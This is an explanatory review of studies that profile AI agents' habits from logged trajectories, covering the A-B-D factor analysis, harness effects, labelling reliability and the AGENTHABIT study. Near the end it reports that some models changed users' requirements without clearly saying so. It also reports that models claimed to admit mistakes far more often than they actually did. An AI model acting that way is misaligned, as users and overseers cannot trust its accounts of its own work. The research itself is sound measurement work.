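The software that runs an AI agent usually logs everything the agent does, so researchers can look for recurring habits without asking a model any questions. Zhao and colleagues used such logs to build a method called A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data). They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks such as fixing software, answering research questions or using a website.

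Each trajectory comes from a model working inside a harness, the software that runs the agent. The harness determines how much of the history the model receives, provides its tools and carries out its commands.

Zhao and colleagues left most of the collection out of their analysis. They removed runs that were very short, involved several agents or came from models outside their target group. They kept only models that had worked on at least two of 12 kinds of task, and took at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness. That left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses. Runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, make up 51% of this sample. Zhao and colleagues write that no single source dominates it, but they list the test's official and community runs as two sources.

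### From one run to 318 numbers

A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each step of each run and picked out up to three short quotes, each showing one action by the agent. It then gave each quote one of ten labels, such as planning, reasoning, evaluating or executing. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed the labels in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. In one of their examples, an agent trying to fix a bug in the web framework Django writes that "it would be prudent to test" its changes, notes that it cannot run a server, and submits them anyway. Their software labeled both remarks as evaluating and the submission as executing.

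Suppose an agent's run has six steps with these labels:

1. Planning, executing
2. Reasoning, executing
3. Planning, executing
4. Evaluating
5. Planning, executing
6. Executing

Zhao and colleagues turn such a sequence into 211 features of four kinds.

| Kind of feature | Number | Example from the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 12 | Planning accounts for 3 of the 10 labels (30%) |
| Co-occurrence | 46 | Planning and executing share 3 steps, compared with 2.5 expected by chance |
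| Sequence | 103 | Of the 4 executing steps that have a next step, 1 leads to planning (25%) |
| Timing | 50 | Planning accounts for 25% of the labels in the first third and 33% in the last |

LIWC adds 107 features from the agent's own prose, including its reasoning, after the researchers strip out code, file names and terminal output.

### Separating the model from the task and the harness

Records of coding agents contain information about the model. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) identified agents from their records nearly 90% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) picked the right one of 24 models 91 to 99% of the time, but they collected separate reference runs for each of three harnesses. They treat a record as the joint product of the model and the harness, because the same model can behave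 differently in another harness.

Zhao and colleagues try to separate the two statistically. For each feature, they fit an equation of this form:

value in one run = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model's tendency + remainder

They then subtract the task and harness effects. If agents in one harness plan ten percentage points more than the same models do elsewhere, they subtract ten points from that harness's runs. The equation has to include the model's tendency. Otherwise, the estimated effect of a harness that ran mostly Claude models would include Claude's habits, and subtracting it would remove them. The researchers also dropped every harness that had run only one model, because the data couldn't separate the harness's effect from the model's.

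The subtraction assumes that a harness changes every model by the same amount. A harness that reminds agents to plan might change a model that rarely plans and hardly affect one that always does. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, tested a related assumption with 12 models and 12 harnesses. They measured the probability each model assigned to the actions in a fixed set of recorded runs, and how adding a component to the harness, such as a planning stage, changed those probabilities. On one benchmark, the combined effect of two components on a single model was close to the sum of their separate effects (a similarity of .90, where 1 means the same direction), but on another it was less close (.63). They did not analyze whether a component affects different models alike, as the subtraction requires.

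### Three filters

A feature had to pass three tests to count as evidence of a trait.

| Test | Method | Threshold | What it excludes | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable within a task | Compute the split-half correlation of the models' averages on each task | .70 | Features driven by a few odd runs | 179 of 318 |
| Consistent across tasks | Correlate the models' averages on one kind of task with their averages on another, for every pair | .30 | Features that separate models only on some tasks | 118 |
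| Different between models | Compute the intraclass correlation, with runs grouped by model | .10 | Features on which models barely differ | 79 |

The first threshold is a conventional minimum for reliability. The researchers based the second on Mischel's figures for people. The third is low, since a feature can pass when differences between models account for only a tenth of the variation between runs. A single run is then a very unreliable measure of a model, but an average over 81 runs would have a reliability of .90 by the Spearman-Brown formula. The models in the sample average about 350 runs each.

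An agent that behaves consistently on one task may not do so across tasks. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, analyzed 9,191 coding runs by six agents. They trained a program to predict success from 12 features, such as the number of steps, and compared runs by how much each feature contributed to the prediction. For an agent using Llama 405B, the average similarity was .35 between runs on the same task but .07 between all its runs. For one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were .81 and .83. The Llama agents all ran in one harness, so the difference may come from the harness rather than the models. The difference also disappeared when Banerjee and Raichura compared the raw features.

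### Six factors and their changes over time

Zhao and colleagues ran separate factor analyses on the 31 remaining action features and the 48 remaining word features. The first two factors in the table come from the action features, and the other four come from the word features.

| Factor | What raises the score | Models with high scores | Models with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating the next action at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
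| Deliberate | Analyzing each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | "We", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.7 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Remarks such as "let me check" and "Great, I can see" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 |
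| Absolutist | "Not", "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models are near the average |

Some of the factors' names are misleading. A model that scores as "talkative" does not necessarily write more, and one that scores as "responsible" is mainly polite and inclusive in its wording.

Newer models tend to be more planful (a correlation of .42 with release date) but less responsible (−.68) and less energetic (−.53). Between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the planfulness score rose from 0.96 standard deviations below average to 1.98 above, while the responsibility score fell from 1.67 above to 1.30 below. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training models to work as agents rewards brief, planned execution over the conversational style of earlier models.

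Scores for single models are less certain than these trends. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 for planfulness, almost two standard deviations above the version released four months later. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear in the results twice, once with a date in its name and once without. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors and by about 3 on the absolutist factor (2.38 and −0.66). If they are the same model, the harness or the choice of tasks probably still affects the scores, and small differences between models mean little.

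The researchers also repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time. The planful and deliberate factors were almost unchanged, with a similarity of at least .97 to the originals. The absolutist factor's similarity to the original fell to .61 without the software engineering tasks, and no matching factor appeared without the dialogue tasks.

This check shows that the two action factors do not depend on any single kind of task. But each repetition again kept only features that were consistent across the remaining tasks, so their consistency is still partly a result of selection. A stricter test would calculate a model's planfulness from 11 kinds of task and measure how well that predicts its planfulness in the twelfth.

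### Planning, ability and labels

Planfulness correlates .38 with task success. Planning may help agents succeed, or the same training may improve both planning and success, in which case the planfulness score is partly a measure of ability. Success and failure can also change what agents do during a run, and so change the record. In 32 coding runs that Gao and colleagues examined, reflecting made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones. Zhao and colleagues balanced successful and failed runs where they could, which should reduce this effect, but they did not compare the planfulness of equally successful models.

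Fujikawa and colleagues did control for success in a different experiment, with 100 open models in one harness. For each model, they found the five others that assigned the most similar probabilities to recorded actions, then ran all the models on new tasks. In a text-based household game, a model's sequence of actions was closer to those of these five models than to those of the rest by 0.88 standard deviations. Adjusting for success rate and model size reduced this difference to 0.61. In three other environments, the adjusted effect was weak, and for some measures it vanished. Success rate therefore does not explain all the differences in how agents work, but the evidence comes mainly from one simple game and does not concern planfulness in particular.

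The labels are a more serious weakness. To check the labels GPT-OSS-120B assigned, one person labeled 56 steps from eight trajectories. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only .30 over all the labels, .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. Two of the people who developed the labels agreed much better (.87), but they labeled sentences from research papers, which are probably clearer than an agent's notes.

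Both action factors depend heavily on the planning and reasoning labels. If a model plans at nearly every step, planning will also follow nearly every evaluation, decision and reflection, so many of the features that define the planful factor must rise together. The deliberate factor depends on reasoning in the same way. Averaging over hundreds of runs would not remove a systematic labeling error. For example, if GPT-OSS-120B labels "let me" as planning, every model that habitually writes "let me" will look planful on every kind of task and pass all three filters.

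A log also contains only the reasoning that the developer makes visible. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of many of its models, which could help explain why most of them score low on planfulness. This is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models also score low (−1.28 and −1.71), and anyone who runs them can see their reasoning.

### Weak agreement with the Big Five

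Zhao and colleagues compared the factors with the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The absolute correlations averaged .11. The energetic factor correlated .07 with extraversion, and the planful factor .12 with conscientiousness. The responsible factor, which the researchers matched with agreeableness, correlated about −.20 with it. The published significance levels imply that they compared about 65 models. With that many models, unrelated scores would produce an average absolute correlation of about .10.

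The researchers compare these results with correlations of about .30 between people's self-reports and matching behavior, and conclude that models' self-reports are largely unrelated to what the models do. But the two measures may concern different things. The questionnaire measures how outgoing and sociable a model says it is, while the energetic score counts expressions such as "Great" in notes written during a programming task. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that even in people, no LIWC category correlated above .14 with a self-reported trait, so by that standard a correlation of .07 between energetic and extraversion is unremarkable. The planful factor should be a fairer match for conscientiousness, but stating a plan at every step is only a small part of being dependable.

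To find out whether the self-reports themselves are at fault, researchers have to ask models about the same behavior that they observe.

### Twenty-three habits in everyday tasks

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, studied agents on tasks closer to ordinary use. When a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet time, for example, a Claude model first asked about the device, while a GPT model gave instructions for several devices. To find such differences systematically, three of the researchers and three language models reviewed 408 trajectories and proposed 716 ways in which agents differed. The researchers reduced these to 23 habits, each with a fixed set of options. For instance, when information is missing, an agent may ask and wait, state its assumptions and continue, or continue without stating them.

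Eighteen models then carried out 86 new tasks three times each, for 4,644 runs. The tasks came from categories of real requests to Claude and allowed several reasonable approaches, which should make ability matter less. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the 18 models, also played the user, answering questions and asking for revisions. All the models had the same instructions and tools, so Song and colleagues did not need to subtract harness effects. However, the habits they found may not carry over to another harness.

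Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged which option each run showed. Three people also judged 17 trajectories, and when most of them agreed, the model matched their judgment 83.5% of the time. Pairs of people agreed 63% of the time on average, so the habits are not always obvious. This comparison with human judgments was more thorough than the check on GPT-OSS-120B.

Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions and, when a user's requirements conflicted, offered an alternative. Qwen and Google models more often left assumptions unstated or changed the requirements without clearly saying so. Claude models tended to suggest several next steps, while Qwen models often suggested none.

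To test whether these profiles depended on particular tasks, the researchers built a profile for each model from some of the tasks and looked for the closest match among profiles built from the rest. With only nine tasks, the closest match was the same model 80% of the time and a model from the same family 99% of the time. With half the tasks, the figures were 90% and 100%. The six factors have not been tested on separate tasks in this way. However, the test compared whole profiles, so a few distinctive habits could identify a model even if its other habits varied from task to task.

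The habits were also hard to change. When Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest option for each habit, the average frequency of those options rose from 3.6% to 23.0%. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, but citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. Training the smaller Gemma 4 12B on Claude Opus 5's trajectories barely changed the distance between its profile and Claude's.

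To collect self-reports, the researchers turned each habit into a multiple-choice question and asked 14 of the models what they typically do. A model's most common answer matched its most common behavior for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random answers. But its answers also matched the behavior of the other 13 models 48.7% of the time, so most of the apparent accuracy came from describing assistants in general. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its answers matched its own behavior 56.5% of the time and other models' behavior 31.8%.

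The questions and the judge used the same definitions, so different constructs cannot explain these mismatches. In 96% of their answers, the models said they openly admit a mistake when a user points one out, but they did so in only 23% of the relevant runs. Some other errors may be due to the setting. For example, the models said in 78% of their answers that they do not search the web, perhaps because the questionnaire did not tell them they would have a search tool.
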